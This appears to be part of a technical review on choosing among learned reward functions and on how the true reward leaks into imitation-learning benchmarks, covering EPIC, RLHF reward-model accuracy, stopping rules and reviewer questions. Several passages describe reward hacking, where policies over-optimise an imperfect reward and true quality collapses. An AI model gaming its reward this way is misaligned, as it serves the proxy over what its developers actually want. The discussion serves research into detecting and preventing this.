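**Likelihood of held-out demonstrations.** A common model in inverse reinforcement learning makes a trajectory τ more probable the more reward it earns:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so a reward can't get a high likelihood just by giving every trajectory a high value. Suppose a demonstrator makes ten one-step trips, eight to A and two to B. The log-likelihood is −6.1 under the true reward and −8.1 under the swapped one, so this criterion picks the right reward, but only because the demonstrator sometimes went to B. If all ten trips had gone to A, the two rewards would have the same likelihood. Multiplying the true reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but it lowers the log-likelihood to −20, because the model then gives mistakes almost no probability. Likelihood therefore tests a reward together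 with an assumption about how often the demonstrator errs.

Z is usually impossible to compute for long tasks. Baimukashev and colleagues avoid computing it when they choose which state features to include in the reward. They estimate each demonstration's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states, and keep the features that best predict this probability. In balancing a pole on a cart, a policy trained on the resulting reward averaged a return of 455 out of 500, compared with 115 using all the candidate features and 93 using hand-picked ones. On two other tasks, using all the features worked about as well as using the selected ones. In a later version, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, rewards with 10 to 20 features produced policies with 73% to 113% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies.

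**Complexity penalties.** Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose between whole classes of reward functions, such as linear, quadratic and cubic ones. If the demonstrator's policy is the best one for a reward, small changes to the policy can't increase its return, so the gradient of the return is zero. For each class, they find the reward with the smallest gradient on the demonstrations and compute

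score = size of the gradient + 2 × complexity penalty

The method selects the class with the lowest score. The penalty is an upper limit on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can match random labels. For weighted sums of features, the penalty grows with the number and size of the features and shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M demonstrations, so more data allows a more complex reward. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would give a gradient of zero, the best possible value.

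In 50 experiments with 1,000 demonstrations each, the method usually picked the right one of five nested classes. The only task was a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The method also requires knowing the form of the demonstrator's policy. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the three-state example, because when the demonstrator always goes to A, the true and swapped rewards both have a gradient of zero and are equally complex.

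**Accuracy on held-out comparisons** is the share of pairs in which the clip or answer that people preferred has the higher learned reward. Shaping can distort it when the clips are short. If people compare one-step clips that start in the same state, the shaped reward ranks every pair wrongly and the swapped reward ranks two thirds of them correctly. Longer clips reduce the effect because most of the potentials cancel within the clip. The distortion matters most when the candidates come from different methods, such as one from demonstrations and another from comparisons.

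### Training a new policy on the reward

A more direct test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and judge how that policy behaves. Judging the policy that trained alongside the reward can mislead. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The rewards were learned from comparisons between clips of an agent that was itself training on the reward. When this agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it earned more true reward, but new agents trained on the finished reward function earned less, so choosing a reward by the original agent's performance would have meant picking the worst ones.

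McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better agents produced mostly good clips, which gave the reward function little training data on the clumsy behaviour of agents early in training. On a simpler task, where the agent should stay in one of two rooms, some new agents earned almost nothing because the reward function gave high values to places the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five reward networks solved this problem but didn't change the original agent's performance, so the benefit was visible only after training new agents.

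Without the true reward, either a person has to judge the new policy's behaviour or state divergence has to serve as a proxy. A bad result may also mean that the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, so the test needs several seeds. A good result may not carry over to other conditions, since the swapped reward passes the test whenever A is reachable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function that closely matched the true one in the grid world where it was learned but gave very different values in altered versions. It is therefore worth retraining in a changed environment too, for example with the usual goal blocked.

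The test should also train policies for as long as the eventual user will. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on corrected rewards were nearly optimal, but performance on a glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had while the rewards were being corrected.

### Why EPIC can't make the choice

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. It first removes the effect of potentials by replacing each reward with

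R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). In the three-state example, with all states equally likely, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true one and the swapped reward is at distance 0.5. EPIC thus ranks them correctly where the raw correlation did not.

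But EPIC can measure a candidate's error only if one of its two inputs is the true reward. It is therefore useful for testing reward-learning methods on benchmarks, and Gleave and colleagues say that such comparisons are rarely possible elsewhere. They suggest measuring the distances between the candidates and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at it. That is weak evidence if all the methods used the same data. If the demonstrations were perfect, for example, the methods could all agree on the swapped reward. Another suggestion, for when the true reward can be queried only a limited number of times, is to use those queries to fit a stand-in that is provably close to it. This is useful for building benchmarks, but a project that could do it could just train on the stand-in.

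A small EPIC distance also guarantees less than it seems to. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16·K·‖R‖·distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those the policies make. In the example, with uniform coverage of all 27 combinations of state, action and next state, K can be as large as 27 and the limit exceeds 2,700, although no policy can lose more than 20. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound in a stricter sense, which requires it to limit the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

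### What reward-model accuracy predicts

The largest body of evidence on choosing between learned rewards comes from research on language models. A reward model, usually trained on human comparisons, scores a chatbot's whole answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to get higher scores. No true reward exists here, so researchers often substitute a strong reward model, which they call the gold reward.

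Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained the same language model separately with six reward models. Five differed in how much of their training data came from the language model's own answers. The sixth was an artificial one that ranked all answers exactly as the gold reward did but shrank the differences between their scores. The table also gives the variance of each reward model's scores across the language model's answers to the same prompt, with all scores put on one scale.

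| Training pairs from the model's own answers | Variance | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a rank correlation of 0.71 with variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the model's own answers and −0.54 with accuracy on the public dataset. Low variance slows learning because training raises the probability of answers that score above average, and if all the likely answers score about the same, their probabilities change slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes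 this minimum ten times longer.

With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass an ordinary 5% significance test. The contrast between variance and accuracy also depends on the artificial model, because variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rank the other five identically. Accuracy on the public dataset ranks these five almost in reverse, so someone choosing between ordinary reward models should measure accuracy on answers from the policy that is about to train. In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on which language model was training.

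*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' benchmark accuracy with how well they work for choosing among answers and for reinforcement learning. For most topics, each benchmark question has one correct and three wrong answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy because they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, for example Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, even though both are built on the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the training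 recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Newer studies also find that accuracy is a weak guide. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tested a corrected accuracy that doesn't count a ranking mistake when the rejected answers all score below the policy's average, because training won't make such answers more likely. It usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The learned reward rose steadily during training with either one, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

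Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported the same problem for language models that judge pairs of short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026). Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size tested than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A checkpoint of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%.

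*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to check a learned reward without a training run. If the learned reward and a trusted expert's scores correlate positively over the policy's answers, a small amount of training should raise the expert's scores too. Under simple assumptions, the expected gain is proportional to their covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations and so reflects both agreement and variance. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that an average of accuracy and variance predicted the gold reward better than either alone, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

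To use this check, one can sample several answers to each of a few dozen prompts, have a trusted judge rate them, and compute the covariance within each prompt for every candidate reward model. The result applies only to the current policy. In the same study, training against a reward model that predicted only a numerical score began to lower the expert's scores within 200 steps, and did so again each time the researchers updated the reward model.

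### Stopping by the gold reward

A policy that trains too long on an imperfect reward starts to exploit the reward's errors, so the true quality of its answers rises and then falls. Researchers can find the peak in experiments with a gold reward model. The gold model labels a set of comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model. At regular intervals the gold model scores the policy's answers, and the researchers can report the highest score. Developers on a real project have no gold reward, so they can't observe this peak.

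The stopping rule can decide which reward model looks better. Raychev and colleagues scored their policies every 10 steps for about 460 steps, using Elo ratings calculated from pairwise wins. A policy trained with their reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while one trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542. The trained judge looks better if training stops at each policy's peak, but worse if both stop at step 460. Averaged over the eight comparisons, policies lost 130 points from peak to end with reasoning judges and 60 with the others.

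Copying the stopping time from a smaller experiment is risky. With the same reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the next size up at around step 320, and the largest at around step 130. Another common precaution is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but Raychev and colleagues' measurements don't establish a safe limit.

The gold reward may also be wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the gold model supplied both the training comparisons and the final scores, so the experiment measures how far the smaller model departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgments. Raychev and colleagues' gold model learned from Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In one of the settings they inspected,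 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A different language model compared the best policies from the two kinds of judge. In 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance, it chose those from the judges that answered immediately.

In a real project, developers can save checkpoints throughout training and have people compare a few of them blind, on prompts that weren't used in training. The comparison should include an early checkpoint, because the learned reward will usually be highest for the latest one, whether or not it is better.

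## Where the true reward leaks in, and how to judge a paper

A method's published performance can depend heavily on the true reward even if the method never trains on it. Gavenski and colleagues write that optimising a policy on the environment's reward goes against the imitation learning paradigm, but that rule covers only training. Researchers also choose the settings, the checkpoint, the demonstrations and the task. To judge how a method would do on a task without a reward, a reader has to find out which of these choices relied on the reward and how much they improved the results.

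### How the reward gets in

The true reward leaks in most directly through a search over configurations. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* tested six algorithms on a simulated two-armed robot that has to fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about 1 mm of tolerance. The search described earlier kept whichever hyperparameters earned the most reward from the environment. A correct insertion adds 100 points to that reward, so the search was in effect selecting settings that solved the task. The paper describes all of this openly, and its statement that the reward is "not used by the learning algorithms" is true of training. Leakage is harder to spot when a paper doesn't explain how its settings were chosen, as with the task-specific settings of RACE in 2026.

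The true reward also leaks in when a paper reports its best checkpoint. For simulated policies given object positions, Mandlekar and colleagues ran 50 test rollouts every 50 epochs over 2,000 epochs of training, and reported each run's highest success rate. With 40 checkpoints to choose from, luck alone raises the reported figure. Repeating this procedure on a robot would take 2,000 rollouts per training run, or 33 hours at one a minute. On a real arm, Mandlekar and colleagues therefore tested only the last checkpoint, over 30 rollouts. It succeeded 97% of the time at lifting a cube, 73% at moving a can and 3% at hanging a tool, while the best checkpoints of simulated policies given camera images had reached 100%, 98% and 67%. The drop reflects both the loss of checkpoint selection and every difference between simulator and robot, and this comparison can't separate the two.

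In addition to its search, the bimanual comparison used the same kind of reporting. It trained ten policies for each entry in its results and reported each policy's best result from ten evaluations. The stated reason is that algorithms peak at different times, for example because some overfit or train unstably. But knowing when to stop an unstable algorithm is one of the hardest problems for a user without a reward, and taking the best evaluation removes that problem. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) is a recent example of better practice, since Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm.

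Researchers can also use the true reward to choose which demonstrations to train on. The blog post that launched BASALT, a competition for agents in the video game Minecraft, illustrates this with an imaginary researcher called Alice. She has 20 demonstrations and suspects that some of them make her agent worse. She trains 20 agents, leaving out a different demonstration each time, checks how much reward each agent earns, and discards the demonstrations whose removal raised the reward. She couldn't do this on a real task, where there would be no reward to check. Some of the improvement she measures may also be due to chance. If all 20 demonstrations were equally good and the normalised return varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the 20 agents would still score about 0.09 above average.

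*CUPID* (2025) does something similar to Alice but states openly that it needs evaluation rollouts. It uses them to estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's expected return, then filters the data accordingly. A fair comparison would let rival methods use the same number of rollouts, perhaps to choose a checkpoint. Filtering without rollouts is difficult. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) reports a negative result from dividing each demonstration into phases and scoring each phase with the metric that is most informative there. Bedi also cites earlier work in which the metric that best detected a defect in the demonstrations was the worst one for choosing training data.

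Benchmark demonstrations often come from an agent trained on the same reward later used to evaluate the imitator. Findings from such data may not carry over to human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that the reward formula ln D − ln(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −ln(1 − D) worked better with human ones. Giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with demonstrations from trained agents but hurt with human ones. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so these specific results may not generalize.

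Episode endings are easy to overlook because they are part of the simulator. If an episode stops when the body falls over, the task already contains the information that falling is bad. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an example of the episode-length bias from Kostrikov and colleagues. An agent that received a constant reward of ln 2 at every step reached a return of 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's, without learning anything from the demonstrations. Half of the ten tasks in Orsini and colleagues' study have endings of this kind, including one that stops when the robot hand drops a pen. With a real hand, someone would have to press a button or program a detector to end the episode, and either one supplies a failure label.

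Default settings can carry reward information from one paper to the next. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) ran two rival methods with their official default settings for each environment. If the original developers found those settings by watching returns in similar environments, the rival methods had already been tuned using the reward, although using official defaults is normally considered fair. This is leakage if the settings were tuned on the test task itself, even if nobody uses the reward in the new experiments. Copying settings found on other tasks is the honest transfer discussed earlier, which Mandlekar and colleagues did when they took settings tuned in simulation to a real robot and did no further tuning there.

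Finally, researchers make design choices by watching returns, often before any formal search begins. When Mandlekar and colleagues added either the gripper's velocity or the joint positions and velocities to their policies' observations of object positions, success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They could measure the value of leaving these inputs out only because the simulator recorded successes, although the omission looks like an ordinary design decision in a finished paper.

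### How much room tuning gives

Orsini and colleagues' results show how much a search can gain from the reward. In their first sweep, they trained agents with 12,083 random configurations on each task. They then removed the options that clearly did worse and ran a second sweep with 25,334 configurations per task. The table gives the normalised return at the end of training for configurations at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

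| Task | First sweep: 90th / 95th / 99th | Second sweep: 90th / 95th / 99th |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 / 1.15 / 1.20 | 1.18 / 1.20 / 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 / 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.07 / 1.11 / 1.17 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Ant | 0.18 / 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.99 / 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 / 0.30 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.87 / 1.01 |
| Hammer, human demonstrations | 0.12 / 0.47 / 2.03 | 0.46 / 1.15 / 3.04 |

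On Humanoid, nine out of ten configurations in the first sweep scored 0.06 or less, so one picked at random will usually produce a policy that barely works. A search of 25 configurations has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of including one from the top 5%, which scores at least 0.30, and a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of including one from the top 1%, which scores at least 0.79. If the search includes such a configuration, selecting by the true reward will find it, apart from measurement noise. A selection method that can't distinguish good runs from bad ones does no better with 25 configurations than with one. Good configurations are more common on Hopper, where a tenth of them reach about the demonstrator's level, so a search of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one.

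The second sweep shows how much inherited search ranges can improve results. Between the sweeps, Orsini and colleagues dropped one of the four reinforcement learning algorithms, one reward formula, the highest and lowest discount factors and the smallest critic networks, among other options. On Humanoid, a search of 25 configurations from the new ranges still has a 72% chance of including one in the top 5%, but a top-5% configuration now scores at least 0.87. The second sweep also added a new way to rescale observations, so pruning may not explain the whole gain. A later paper that borrows these ranges and tests on Humanoid benefits from the pruning even if it selects its own runs without the reward. Earlier results informed even the first sweep, since Orsini and colleagues had checked by hand that its ranges covered the best values.

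These percentiles partly reflect lucky seeds, so retraining a top-1% configuration would probably give a somewhat lower score.

The score of 3.04 in the last row of the table means that the policy earned about three times as much reward as the human demonstrator. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations failed, which would make the human average easy to beat. They also note that the human demonstrators weren't trying to maximise this reward. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, and a person may stop slightly earlier. Choosing configurations by reward on such tasks can favour policies that earn more reward by departing from the demonstrations. That is reasonable if the reward is what one wants, but it no longer tests imitation.

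### When two methods swap places

Tuning on the reward raises some methods' scores more than others. In this invented example, someone trains two methods with five configurations each and measures their normalised returns.

| Method | Returns of the five configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, sensitive to its settings | 0.95, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B, less sensitive | 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.78 |

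If we choose each method's configuration by its true reward, A beats B by 0.95 to 0.85. If we use a proxy score that ranks each method's second-best configuration first, B wins by 0.80 to 0.60. If we choose at random, B leads by 0.28 on average. Both methods get the same number of tries and the same treatment in all three cases.

The size of the search matters too. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, report the expected reward of the best of K random configurations, for K from 1 to 45. For n measured configurations with scores sorted from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, vₙ, one can estimate it as

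expected best of K = Σ vᵢ · [(i/n)^K − ((i − 1)/n)^K]

The bracket is the probability that configuration i is the best of K random draws, with repeats allowed. For the two invented methods this gives:

| Configurations tried, K | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Method B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

B is better for anyone who can measure the reward of at most five configurations, and A is better from six onwards. A paper that reports only the score at K = 10 doesn't show this. The score at K = 1 is especially useful because it needs no selector, and the rise from there shows how much of the final score depends on having a selector.

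The bimanual comparison contains a real case of such a swap. After finding the best settings for each algorithm, the researchers raised or lowered the numerical settings by 15% in many combinations and averaged the results. The scores below are standardised separately for each column, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Algorithm | Tuned settings | Settings shifted by 15% |
|---|---|---|
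| Diffusion Policy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 0.44 | −1.35 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| DAgger | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| ACT | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 0.40 | 0.25 |

DAgger asks an expert to label the states that the learner reaches, and implicit cloning learns a function that scores possible actions. GAIL fell from second place to last, while plain cloning rose from third to first. GAIL's fall is large, although the gaps among the other algorithms are small. A 15% error is also modest for someone without a reward, since the search itself covered learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. These figures still use the reward to pick the best of ten evaluations in each run, so they probably understate the difficulty. According to the paper, though, GAIL would benefit from training beyond the limit of about two days.

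The same paper measured the Wasserstein distance between the tuned policies' states and actions and the expert's. Diffusion Policy, GAIL and cloning earned the most reward but had the largest distances, so selecting by distance would have reversed part of the ranking. This is only a mild warning about distance-based selection, because all six tuned algorithms scored at least as well as the expert, leaving little to distinguish them.

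Sensitivity can also bias a comparison in the other direction. Orsini and colleagues compared several ways to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. One of them, PUGAIL, trains the discriminator on the assumption that some of the agent's behaviour is already good. It did relatively poorly when they drew all settings at random, partly because it needs an unusually low discriminator learning rate. In a separate test with tuned settings, it beat the overall favourite, spectral normalisation, on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Both rankings are valid, but random draws favour methods that work with almost any settings, so they can underrate a method that does very well once its settings are tuned on the true reward.

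### Reporting results both ways

Boborzi and colleagues make the effect of stopping on the reward visible by giving results with and without it. Their method, SOIL-TDM, learns from the demonstrator's states alone. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the agent's transitions from one state to the next and the demonstrator's. They write this divergence as the average, over the agent's own rollouts, of the sum over all steps of

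ln p(s′ | s, a) + ln π(a | s) − ln π′(a | s′, s) − ln μ_E(s′ | s)

Here p predicts the next state, π′ infers the action from two successive states, and μ_E is the probability that the demonstrator would move from s to s′. Neural networks estimate all three. The policy is trained to lower this quantity, so its loss also serves as a score for choosing a checkpoint.

The SOIL-TDM paper compares its method with three other state-only methods in five simulated environments, with three training runs per setting. When each method's checkpoint was chosen by its own reward-free score, SOIL-TDM matched or beat the others everywhere except on Humanoid with two or four demonstrations and on Walker2D with two. The results of the two adversarial methods varied widely. SOIL-TDM was still competitive or better when checkpoints were chosen by the true reward, but the paper concludes that its advantage is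 greatest without the reward, so readers who saw only the reward-based results would miss much of the reason to use it.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of each method from that of the score used to choose its checkpoint, because no score was applied to all the methods, though state divergence could have been. SOIL-TDM's own score is also imperfect, since it can fall below zero, which a true divergence never does. Boborzi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned models that add up over an episode. The reward-free results cover only the choice of checkpoint. The paper doesn't explain how they chose a discount factor of 0.7 for HalfCheetah and Walker2D and 0.9 for the other bodies. They also tried several entropy settings for one rival method and kept the one that "worked best", without naming the measure.

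### A benchmark with no reward to look at

BASALT removes the problem at its source. Shah and colleagues designed four Minecraft tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and lure two animals into it, and build a house in the style of the surrounding village. Each task comes with a short written description and a set of human demonstrations, but, as CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) puts it, "no pre-specified reward function". (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.)

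To judge the finished agents, a rater reads the description, watches videos of two agents in the same test world and picks the one that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, converts these wins and losses into a score for each agent. The organisers rescale the scores on each task to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then average them over the four tasks. The 2022 competition, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), also ranked entries by human judgement and TrueSkill.

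Teams may use almost any technique. They can write their own approximate scores or have people give feedback on their agents during development, since both would be possible in a real project. They may not extract extra information from the simulator, because it wouldn't be available in a real task. To tune 500 checkpoints by true performance, a team would therefore need people to watch them all, which makes the effort behind such tuning visible.

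Shah and colleagues acknowledge that human raters won't all give the same answers and may care too much about unimportant features. Human judgement is also slow, so BASALT is a poor tool for studying thousands of configurations. A simulator with a hidden reward is better for that, provided the reward stays hidden until selection is over.

### Is the reward only a measuring instrument?

Researchers who tune on the true reward can reasonably argue that every benchmark has to measure performance, that they apply the same measure to all methods, and that bad settings would obscure what the algorithms can do. The bimanual comparison similarly defends best-checkpoint reporting as suitable for comparing algorithms that peak at different times.

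Tuning with the true reward can make the difference between a policy that barely works and a decent one, as on Humanoid, even though it extracts very little information. Picking one configuration out of 25 takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, while reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step. Collecting those few bits also takes many rollouts. At ten evaluations of 50 episodes per configuration, Orsini and colleagues' first sweep used about six million scored rollouts on each task.

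Tuning with the true reward is defensible when the claim is about what an algorithm can achieve with good settings. Orsini and colleagues, for example, wanted to know which design choices matter, and the true reward is the right measure for that. It is also defensible when researchers choose settings on one group of tasks and report results on another without changing them. A ranking of methods is also reliable if it stays the same at every tuning budget, including a budget of one random configuration.

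It fails when a paper goes on to recommend a method for tasks that have no reward. The user of such a method has to choose settings with a proxy, and Hussenot and colleagues found on the Adroit hand tasks that this can cost a great deal. Equal treatment doesn't help, because methods differ in how much they gain from the same search, as in the invented example. Often the treatment isn't even equal. Weihs and colleagues warn that researchers may tune their own method more than its rivals without meaning to. They trained 50 configurations of every method on most of their tasks, and on another they tuned a competing method and used its settings for all the rest, including their own. (Their method also trains on the reward, so selecting by reward leaks nothing into it, although it does help the pure imitation methods in the comparison.)

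### Questions for a reviewer

If a paper doesn't explain how it chose its settings and checkpoints, the cautious assumption is that it used the true reward, and that its results are an upper limit on what anyone could achieve without that reward. These questions help determine how far to trust the results.

1. What exactly picked the winning configuration? "Validation performance" can mean error on held-out demonstrations or reward in a separate set of episodes, and only the error is free of leakage.
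2. How many configurations did each method get, counting informal trials of the authors' own method?
3. Is the reported checkpoint the last one, one chosen by a stated proxy, or the best of many? If it is the best, did the authors test it again on fresh rollouts?
4. Where did the default settings and search ranges come from? Settings that someone tuned on the same benchmark bring its reward with them.
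5. Do any settings differ between tasks? Each difference needs a reason that doesn't depend on the returns.
6. Who or what produced the demonstrations, and did anyone remove some of them after seeing how the trained agents performed?
7. Do episodes end early on failure or success? If so, how well does an agent do with a constant reward?
8. Did the authors choose the observations, the reward formula or other parts of the design by comparing returns on the test tasks?
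9. Does the ranking of methods survive a random choice of settings, or selection by one reward-free score applied to all of them?
10. How many rollouts did someone or something score for success, including those used for tuning, and could the intended user afford that many?
11. Does the conclusion concern the best an algorithm can do, or what a user without a reward should expect? Results tuned on the reward support only the claim about the best case.
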